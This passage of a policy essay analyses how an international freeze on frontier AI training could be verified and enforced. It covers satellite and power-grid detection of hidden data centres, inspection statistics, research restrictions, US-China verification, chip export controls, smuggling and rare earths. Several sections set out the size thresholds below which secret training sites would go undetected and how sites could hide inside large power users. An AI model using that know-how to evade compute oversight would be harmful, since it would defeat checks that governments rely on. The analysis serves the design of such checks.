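Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

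Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to find it. Epoch has traced just 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites and used only public information. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

From above, data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat and needs cooling equipment that looks oddly large for such a small building. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis, and that a more determined search might find smaller sites. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel,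 and a site with 100 chips has no distinctive exterior.

The number of places to check rises at the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses also use around 0.1 MW.

How much a small site matters depends on how long it would need to finish a forbidden run. An H100 running at about 40 percent of its 16-bit maximum performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time for a run is the total FLOP divided by the number of chips times that rate:

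| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

At the faster 8-bit rate that the MIRI draft assumes, each of these times would be 2.5 times shorter.

Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect, could pass the limit in a month. A site with just under 10,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, roughly 250 times the limit.

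Other proposals would be easier to police because they allow larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under a 10^27 ban, a site just small enough to avoid satellite detection would need about eight years to exceed the limit. But developers could then legally train models with up to 1,000 times the compute that the MIRI draft permits, so the freeze would be much weaker.

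All this assumes that the owner has not tried to hide the site. When Koopmanschap and Barten allow for deliberate concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and that each year's chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's. After three years at that rate, a 10 MW site could do the work of about 40,000 H100s rather than 10,000, if its owner could get the new chips.

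Developers are also learning to split a training run between many sites. If this method keeps scaling up, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Watching the power grid

In ordinary training, the machines exchange updates constantly, so developers put them in one building. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. Hundreds of small sites could share a training run this way without being visible to satellites. Every site would still need electricity, and Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines whether monitoring the American grid would reveal them.

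Parshall starts with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under the MIRI draft. In use, each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt (kW). Cooling adds roughly 60 percent, for a total of about 26 kW, or about what 20 average American homes use. Parshall therefore rules out running the cluster on an ordinary household meter and looks at businesses.

An AI training site with its own electricity meter would usually stand out, because training runs around the clock and keeps the site's average load close to its peak. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average, but most of these use far more by day than by night, so their average load is only about half of their peak. Among buildings that average more than 50 kW, Parshall found only 6 in a measured sample of 796 with an average above 90 percent of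 the peak, and almost none in a national computer model.

Utilities can also look for load that customers' meters do not show by comparing the power on a supply line with what the meters beyond it record. On data from the Caltech campus, this removed most of the background, leaving noise of about 4 or 5 kW. The increase from a 26 kW site switching on was five to seven times larger.

The method has worked against other hidden loads. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings across its network and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Sacramento's utility flagged customers averaging only 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what 16 chips would draw.

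Power data is much less useful when a small site sits inside a larger electricity user. Parshall assumes that a site could go unnoticed if the user's average load were at least five times the site's, and counts about 235,000 American premises large enough to hide a 16-chip site. Fewer than a thousand could hide 2,048 chips, and around fifty could hide 20,000, nearly all of them well-documented plants such as refineries and steel mills. Inspectors would have to visit these places, because they could not tell from meter data which ones to suspect.

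They would not have to visit all of them. If k premises contain secret sites and inspectors visit a random fraction f of the candidates, the chance of finding at least one site is

1 − (1 − f)^k

A large run needs many small sites, so inspectors have many chances to find one. Parshall calculated how many visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of a find within two years:

| Training total | Secret 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
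|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 |

In Parshall's worst case for the inspectors, the three figures rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. The American workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year, so a determined government could manage most of this.

A training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth the size of Parshall's smallest example, would be much harder to catch. At the chip speed Parshall assumes, it would need only two 16-chip sites over two years, and by the same formula inspectors would have to visit about 91,000 premises a year. Grid monitoring could therefore help enforce a ceiling near the 2025 frontier but would offer little protection against small violations of the draft.

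The estimates also depend on every visit finding any chips hidden at the site. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power and covers only the United States. But a secret network needs people as well as electricity, and any of those people could report it. Each 16-chip site would need about one hands-on repair a year, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice an unusual installation.

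### Research that needs few chips

Enforcing a freeze that restricts research as well as compute requires detecting much smaller projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a separate paper by the MIRI draft's lead author, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them had needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in about four days, and the MIRI draft would not require a cluster of that size to be registered. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

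However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a large scale, so researchers have to repeat the promising ones with far more compute. The people running a secret project would want to use large clusters for this, but most of those would already be under inspection. Scher proposes that inspectors, or software acting for them, check the training code on these clusters for methods that nobody has published or declared. This review could stop anyone from using a secret laboratory's discovery on most of the world's chips, though it could not prevent the discovery itself.

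Scher lists 28 possible checks on research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US financial regulator, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. At companies that openly do related work, Scher favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do, with humans looking only at suspicious cases.

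Criminal penalties would probably keep most researchers and investors away from the forbidden work. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. A government that chose the best of them and gave them chips could still run a serious project.

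AI that can do research by itself would weaken the checks that rely on people. A secret project now needs both experts and compute, but Scher expects it will eventually need only compute. It would then have far fewer employees who might talk, and inspectors would have nobody to interview. Inspectors could still monitor what AI models were doing on declared chips, and Scher thinks people would object to this less than to surveillance of human researchers. They couldn't monitor undeclared chips, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult part of enforcing research limits.

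### Who would inspect the enforcers?

Parshall assumes that a country's utilities and meters can be trusted, so the method suits a government looking for a company or private group that is training AI in secret. A government that runs the secret project itself may also control the utility, the inspectors and the police. A foreign rival could rely on grid data only if its own inspectors tested the meters and chose which premises to visit.

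The United States and China own much of the world's AI hardware and employ many of its best researchers, so they would be among the countries most able to cheat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes the US vice president, JD Vance, who said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might continue. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

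Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, neither country could insist on entering a suspicious warehouse in the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one. A right of entry would therefore help only if governments were willing to accuse each other openly.

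Researchers from several countries are studying what kinds of verification the US and Chinese governments might accept. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches to checking whether a country is keeping its commitments, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They think verification could widen the scope for cooperation, and recommend that governments turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked. But they say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. This supports a programme of joint trials, but not a promise that the two countries could verify a freeze now.

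Much of this work tries to answer a narrow question without revealing anything else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends checking specific claims about a system while withholding the model's weights and data, and combining these checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case for cryptography, which can already prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing the weights or data. Such checks could make inspections of declared data centres much easier to accept, but they cannot show that a government has declared all of its data centres.

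### When inspection helps the inspector attack

Inspectors looking for forbidden AI may also learn things that would help their own country win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They model a state that is tempted to arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state complies when

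(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, and the first state loses that reward if it is caught or openly succeeds. G is how much better off the first state is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying.

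Suppose, for illustration, that S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The rival must then detect at least a third of attempts in each period if λ is 0.1, and at least about 88 percent if λ doubles to 0.2. For AI, this means inspectors need much better access when a secret project can succeed quickly.

Coe and Vaynman also limit how high τ can go. Better access raises the chance of detection, but it can also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses, and at some point the rival would do better to exploit them than to keep the agreement. The inspected state will refuse access beyond that point. If the rival needs more access than that to deter cheating, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

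Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons at the time. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, because spies could count ships under construction and no country had to admit inspectors.

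The danger is greatest where the restricted equipment is small, resembles civilian equipment or sits beside other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that when inspectors cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they need better intelligence or deeper access to verify a limit.

A large AI data centre is easier to spot than most comparable technology, but its use is harder to judge. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Inspectors checking a training limit could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do national security work. Daley therefore wants inspection systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check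 what information has left the building. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a hostile government.

Better analysis could also make the problem worse. The same AI tools that spot a forbidden training run could extract military information from harmless-looking records, and a rival could store those records to analyze later with better tools. Fear of this would lead the inspected country to release less, and the other side would then demand more access to compensate. Daley discusses an agreement that requires large training runs to be declared but lets development continue. A ban would probably need even more access, because a single hidden violation would matter more.

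The height of the ceiling therefore matters politically as well as technically. If a freeze restricted only runs that required enormous data centres, each country could check much of the other's compliance from space, just as the naval powers used spies to check each other's. The MIRI draft's lower ceiling would stop more of the dangerous work, but inspectors would need to enter ordinary commercial buildings, some of which would belong to defence contractors. A country with a closed political system would have more to hide at many of these places. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that if inspectors could learn whether a country was complying and nothing else, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat. The privacy technology that Dong and Amodo describe could therefore make an otherwise impossible agreement possible, at least for declared sites.

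### False alarms and lost time

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Real inspectors would regularly make false accusations. In Parshall's measured sample, 0.8 percent of the larger commercial buildings used power as steadily as a training site. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings that draw more than 25 kW on average, utilities would flag about 7,100 of them. Even if those included 130 secret sites, fewer than one in fifty flagged buildings would contain one. The national computer model implies that only about 14 buildings use power that steadily, in which case a flag would be strong evidence of a secret site. Utilities would need to do a real survey to find out which figure is closer.

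Random searches of larger users' premises would involve no accusations, but they would disturb many innocent people. With 131 secret sites among 235,000 premises, inspectors would enter about 1,800 buildings for every site they found. Businesses would complain, and foreign inspectors would make the visits even less popular.

Intelligence agencies can also err by interpreting a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Coe and Vaynman report that the American judgement in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden programmes before, so analysts did not expect to find direct proof. The United States invaded the following year, but the weapons did not exist. Under an AI freeze, a country that had once hidden a data centre would find it very hard to prove that it had no others.

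Officials will also disagree about how much certainty is enough. In 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley observes that neither number came from the seismologists. Each government was deciding how much doubt it would accept. Opponents of an AI freeze could similarly treat any imaginable way to hide chips as proof that the freeze can't be verified, while supporters could accept weak monitoring because they want a deal.

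Even a correct alarm helps only if it leaves time to act. Parshall sets a two-year window for finding a secret run because, if a freeze slows progress in hardware and algorithms, a run much longer than that would be overtaken by one that started later with better methods. In the example with 131 sites, inspectors who spread their visits evenly would have about a 52 percent chance of finding a site within six months and a 77 percent chance within a year. Finding one site would not reveal the rest of the network, and investigators would still have to establish who was behind it.

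Then governments would have to decide what to do. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States and China have discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Either government could use such a system to ask an urgent question about a suspicious site, but the other would not be obliged to answer. Daley recommends continuous records from declared clusters, a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences agreed in advance. Without these measures, inspectors may find a forbidden run only after the developers have finished the model and copied it.

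If an informer revealed a secret site with 10,000 H100s two months after training began, the site could already have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each week that governments spent arguing would allow another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than twice what the MIRI draft permits for an entire training run.

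## Can control of chips stop others from building?

An enforcer would need to search less for hidden data centres if nobody could get the chips to fill them. Any step in chipmaking that only one or a few companies can carry out is a chokepoint, because a government with power over those companies can cut off a customer or a whole country.

### From lithography to finished chips

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The most advanced machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China. The United States also has some control over these exports because ASML makes the light source in California. Older machines from ASML and Japan's Nikon use 193-nanometre light. Factories can still make fairly advanced chips with these older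 machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

Factories also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer. Most of the best machines come from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Each processor that TSMC makes with this equipment has to sit close to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it running. TSMC does much of the packaging that joins the two. Nvidia also supplies the software that most developers use with its finished AI chips, which engineers call accelerators.

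| Step | Leading companies | Governments with control | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States | A prototype, with working chips perhaps between 2028 and 2030 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, and the United States through the equipment | SMIC, which reached 7 nanometres about four years after TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, about four years behind |
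| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Available now in smaller volumes |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei and Cambricon, already on sale |

These lags are rough estimates. The dates for lithography come from Reuters, which reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips, so even 2030 would be quick. A country without China's engineers and factories would need much longer at every step.

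The United States can control much of this chain although most of the factories are abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a foreign company needs an American licence to export certain goods made with American technology, which every advanced chip factory uses. But the controls work well only if other governments cooperate. Bauerle Danzman (2026) argues in *A Strategy of Extraction* that the chip supply chain is much harder for one country to control than the dollar system. Nearly 30 percent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers, so going along with Washington is expensive for the Dutch.

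### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

Western governments tried something similar during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, agreed not to sell the Soviet Union and its allies weapons, nuclear equipment or civilian technology with important military uses. CoCom eventually had seventeen members, including most of NATO, Japan and Australia. It had a small office in Paris but no treaty. Members decided by consensus what to restrict, and each enforced the lists under its own law. In the early years American pressure helped hold the group together, since a 1951 law allowed the United States to cut off aid to countries that sold forbidden goods to the Soviet bloc.

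Members often wanted to sell more than the lists allowed. Britain dropped the stricter limits on trade with China in 1957, and others followed. In the 1970s the United States itself asked for many exceptions for its companies.

Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported the sale to CoCom in late 1985, about three years after the first delivery, but the public learned of it only in 1987. Congress then banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, and Japan tightened its export law. The Soviet Union kept the machines. American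 officials blamed them for quieter Soviet submarines, although the Soviet navy had begun quieting its submarines before the machines arrived.

CoCom probably slowed Soviet computing. The Soviet Union lagged by years and chose to copy IBM's computers, but its planning system would have held it back anyway, and historians cannot fully separate the two causes. The Western countries could also tolerate leaks because they kept developing better technology, and were already building a computer's successor by the time a smuggled one reached Moscow. Enforcers of a freeze would lose this protection because they would have stopped at a fixed ceiling, so each leak would help an outsider catch up with them or overtake them.

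### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned selling China the best AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* lists the rules that followed under President Biden, and Bauerle Danzman traces the reversals under President Trump.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred top AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment |
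| October 2023 | Changed the performance limits to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| December 2024 | Added HBM, more equipment and many Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but abandoned it in May |
| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
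| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allowed sales of the stronger H200 for 25 percent of the revenue |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and sales to five more countries |

Nvidia adapted to each new limit. After the 2022 rule, it sold China the H800, which had about the same processing power as the H100 but slower links to other chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. When the 2023 rule barred the H800, Nvidia designed the H20. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that the H20 has much less processing power but fast memory, which makes it poor for training large models but good for inference.

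Officials in the Trump administration argued that if Nvidia could not sell to China, Huawei would take its customers and use the revenue to improve. They hoped that Chinese developers who bought American chips would stay dependent on them. Rhodium Group doubts they would, because Beijing has wanted its companies to become independent since the 2022 controls and sees any relaxation as temporary. A policy of selling China better chips whenever Huawei improves gives Beijing another reason to help Huawei.

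The H200 was a much larger concession. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes it as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the export conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exports of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers, they cannot delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples.

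Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, warned that the sales would triple the AI computing power China added in the following year, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. That did not happen. AlterNet cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies held back from buying because of guidance from Beijing, and that requirements from both governments had obstructed the sales. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026. China's wish for self-reliance therefore helped keep out chips that the United States had become willing to sell.

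### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Far more chips seem to have reached Chinese companies without licences. Grunewald estimates that almost half of China's AI compute comes from smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres.

Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to distinguish legal chip rental from smuggling. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if no chips were misplaced, the owner, the seller and the American government had trouble agreeing on the location of tens of thousands of chips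 in a friendly country.

In other alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business would need. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 MW of power, when all of Thailand's data centres had a capacity of only a few hundred MW.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total higher than most estimates do, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be enough to power more than a million H100s, at Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 130 MW per 100,000 chips. Part of the evidence is public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records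 where it first went, so the gap includes goods that passed through a third country, many of which could be ordinary, unrestricted servers. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which Nanos and colleagues take as a sign that many contain AI chips. The trade figures are better evidence of large-scale smuggling than of any exact total, which depends on the firm's private data.

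The United States acted against the renting of chips in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries a significant amount of computing power. Sellers also need a licence to supply these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. The Bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

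*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so a site could rent out roughly 760 H100s before it needed a licence. Running at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only 38 days to perform 10^24. The rule could therefore obstruct frontier training while doing almost nothing to enforce the MIRI draft's limit. A Chinese company could also try to rent chips at several unconnected sites, since the rule adds sites together only if they work as a linked whole.

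Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for some data centres on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the firm counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. A government that shares the enforcers' goal can therefore stop shipments within weeks, because companies fear losing access to American technology.

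Taking chips back is much harder. In guidance issued in May 2026, the Bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences. But according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), data centres that had received chips without the right licence did not, for the time being, have to stop using them. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

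Legal exports will also make a future freeze harder to enforce. Bauerle Danzman reports that the United Arab Emirates has secured access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If each were only as fast as an H100, one year's supply could perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half. If the Emirates later refused to join a freeze, an embargo would stop new chips from arriving but not remove the chips already there.

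### China's answer in rare earths

China has its own chokepoint. It refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs sharply, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them. Car makers and other manufacturers soon ran short.

The H20 sales resumed that summer. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested they were a concession in return for magnets, although Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. Washington had also restricted chip-design software that spring, but it lifted the restriction during the trade negotiations. Rhodium Group distinguishes controls like these, which the administration used for bargaining, from those on chipmaking equipment, which it kept.

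China announced much wider rare-earth controls in October 2025. At the end of that month the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a truce, which TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes. China paused the new restrictions, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export bans to companies owned by sanctioned Chinese firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) implements the American suspension until 9 November 2026. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) concludes that fear of disrupted trade was reshaping American strategy.

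An enforcer can prepare by opening rare earth mines and refineries or stockpiling magnets, but new refineries take years. Until then, a rival can retaliate each time the enforcer tightens the controls. Officials were already preparing for a Chinese response when the United States announced the November 2026 rule in the week of Trump's visit to China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The administration went ahead anyway, though it was divided over chip sales. Rare earths have therefore made American controls less consistent but have not ended them.

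### Fewer chips, nearly as good models

The controls have greatly reduced the number of chips China can make. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the chips' performance and find that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit the most important ways it could grow.

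Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has moved the training version of its next Ascend 960 chip forward by nine months, while admitting that supply cannot keep up with demand. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate China's market for AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites a forecast of Chinese makers' combined share. Market share doesn't show whether China has enough chips, because a Chinese company can gain share simply because Nvidia has left, and a country could buy 90 percent of its chips at home and still have far too few.

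Past output is also uncertain. Rhodium Group describes how Huawei used two obscure design firms as fronts to buy processors from TSMC. The American government put Huawei's own capacity in 2025 at 200,000 chips, while others estimated 700,000 or more, including the TSMC processors. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for foreign factories to accept orders from such fronts.

The effect on models looks much smaller. In July 2026, an Anthropic executive put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said it would be longer without distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic supports tighter controls, so it has reason to emphasise how close the competition is, but that lead is small compared with the gap in chip production. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, as Scher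 and colleagues estimate, a 25-fold difference in compute is equivalent to about three years of algorithmic progress.

Several things probably explain the difference. Chinese developers also have smuggled, rented and older, legally bought Nvidia chips, and they can copy published methods. A single training run also needs only part of a country's compute, so a shortage may limit how many experiments developers run and how many customers they serve before it affects their best model. Even so, FDD says that DeepSeek and other leading companies have struggled to improve their models for lack of computing power, and Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, describes DeepSeek and Moonshot as having more money than compute to spend it on.

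If the United States could end all smuggling and remote access, and Grunewald's estimate is right, China would lose almost half of its AI compute. Algorithmic progress at the same rate would make up for the loss in seven or eight months. A freeze that also stopped research into algorithms would make the loss last longer, but only in countries that obeyed it.

Chip controls cannot keep China below a fixed computing limit. A freeze requires that, whereas a country in a race can benefit from just slowing its rival by a year. If Huawei made only 200,000 chips in 2025, the lowest estimate, and each did half the work of an H100, together they could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Denying chips to China could make a much larger run slow and expensive, and denying them to a poor or small country could stop it from getting started, but China's government would have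 to agree to stay under a low limit.

### Threatening to throttle trade

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using trade to get that agreement. They argue that China will not accept a mutual slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions, which they call "throttling", if China refuses a deal. The restrictions would then depend on China's response, whereas since 2022 Washington has mostly used its controls to keep China behind.

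An example with invented numbers shows what such a threat requires. Suppose the Chinese government values continued racing at 50 and a mutual slowdown at 40, so it would refuse the slowdown. If throttling reduced the value of racing by 20, to 30, China would prefer the slowdown. But if China expects the United States to keep throttling after a deal, the slowdown also loses 20, falling to 20, and China would rather race. The offer to stop throttling therefore matters as much as the threat. The U.S. government allowed H20 sales, banned them, and allowed them again within a few months, which makes its promises about chips less believable.

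The threat also has to contain something new. The United States already bans the sale of its best chips and much of its chipmaking equipment to China, so it has less left to take away. It could offer to lift existing controls, but that would give China more of the compute that the slowdown is meant to limit. MIRI's idea of giving countries access to supervised clusters would avoid some of this problem, because Chinese companies could use more chips without being able to train whatever they liked. The United States could also offer trade concessions unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs.

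Critics object that every restriction makes China try harder to replace American technology. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls gained time, but argues that they also created a separate Chinese industry that Washington cannot influence. A threat to throttle trade would confirm Beijing's belief that depending on the United States is risky. It might lead to a few years of restraint and then leave the enforcers with no chokepoint.

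The objection is stronger for finished accelerators than for the equipment used to make them. Chinese companies already design usable accelerators, and a ban on Nvidia's chips gives them guaranteed customers. But Chinese companies cannot easily buy or copy an EUV machine, however much the government spends. Rhodium Group wrote in 2025 that it was too early to judge the equipment controls, partly because Tokyo Electron and ASML could still service machines in China's advanced factories. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped that servicing, output would probably begin to fall as parts wore out, even before China needed new machines.

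Much of the drive for self-reliance would also continue without new threats. Rhodium Group expects Chinese developers to keep preparing for another American crackdown even while they can buy American chips. A new threat may therefore add only modestly to that drive, but the enforcers could use it for only a limited time. If the first Chinese EUV machines produce working chips around 2030, and factories then need several years to use them at scale, the threat of withholding chipmaking equipment could remain useful into the early 2030s, which would not be long enough for a freeze that had to last for decades.

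### When the enforcer stops building as well

No government has imposed chip controls while giving up frontier AI itself, so any account of the effects is inference.

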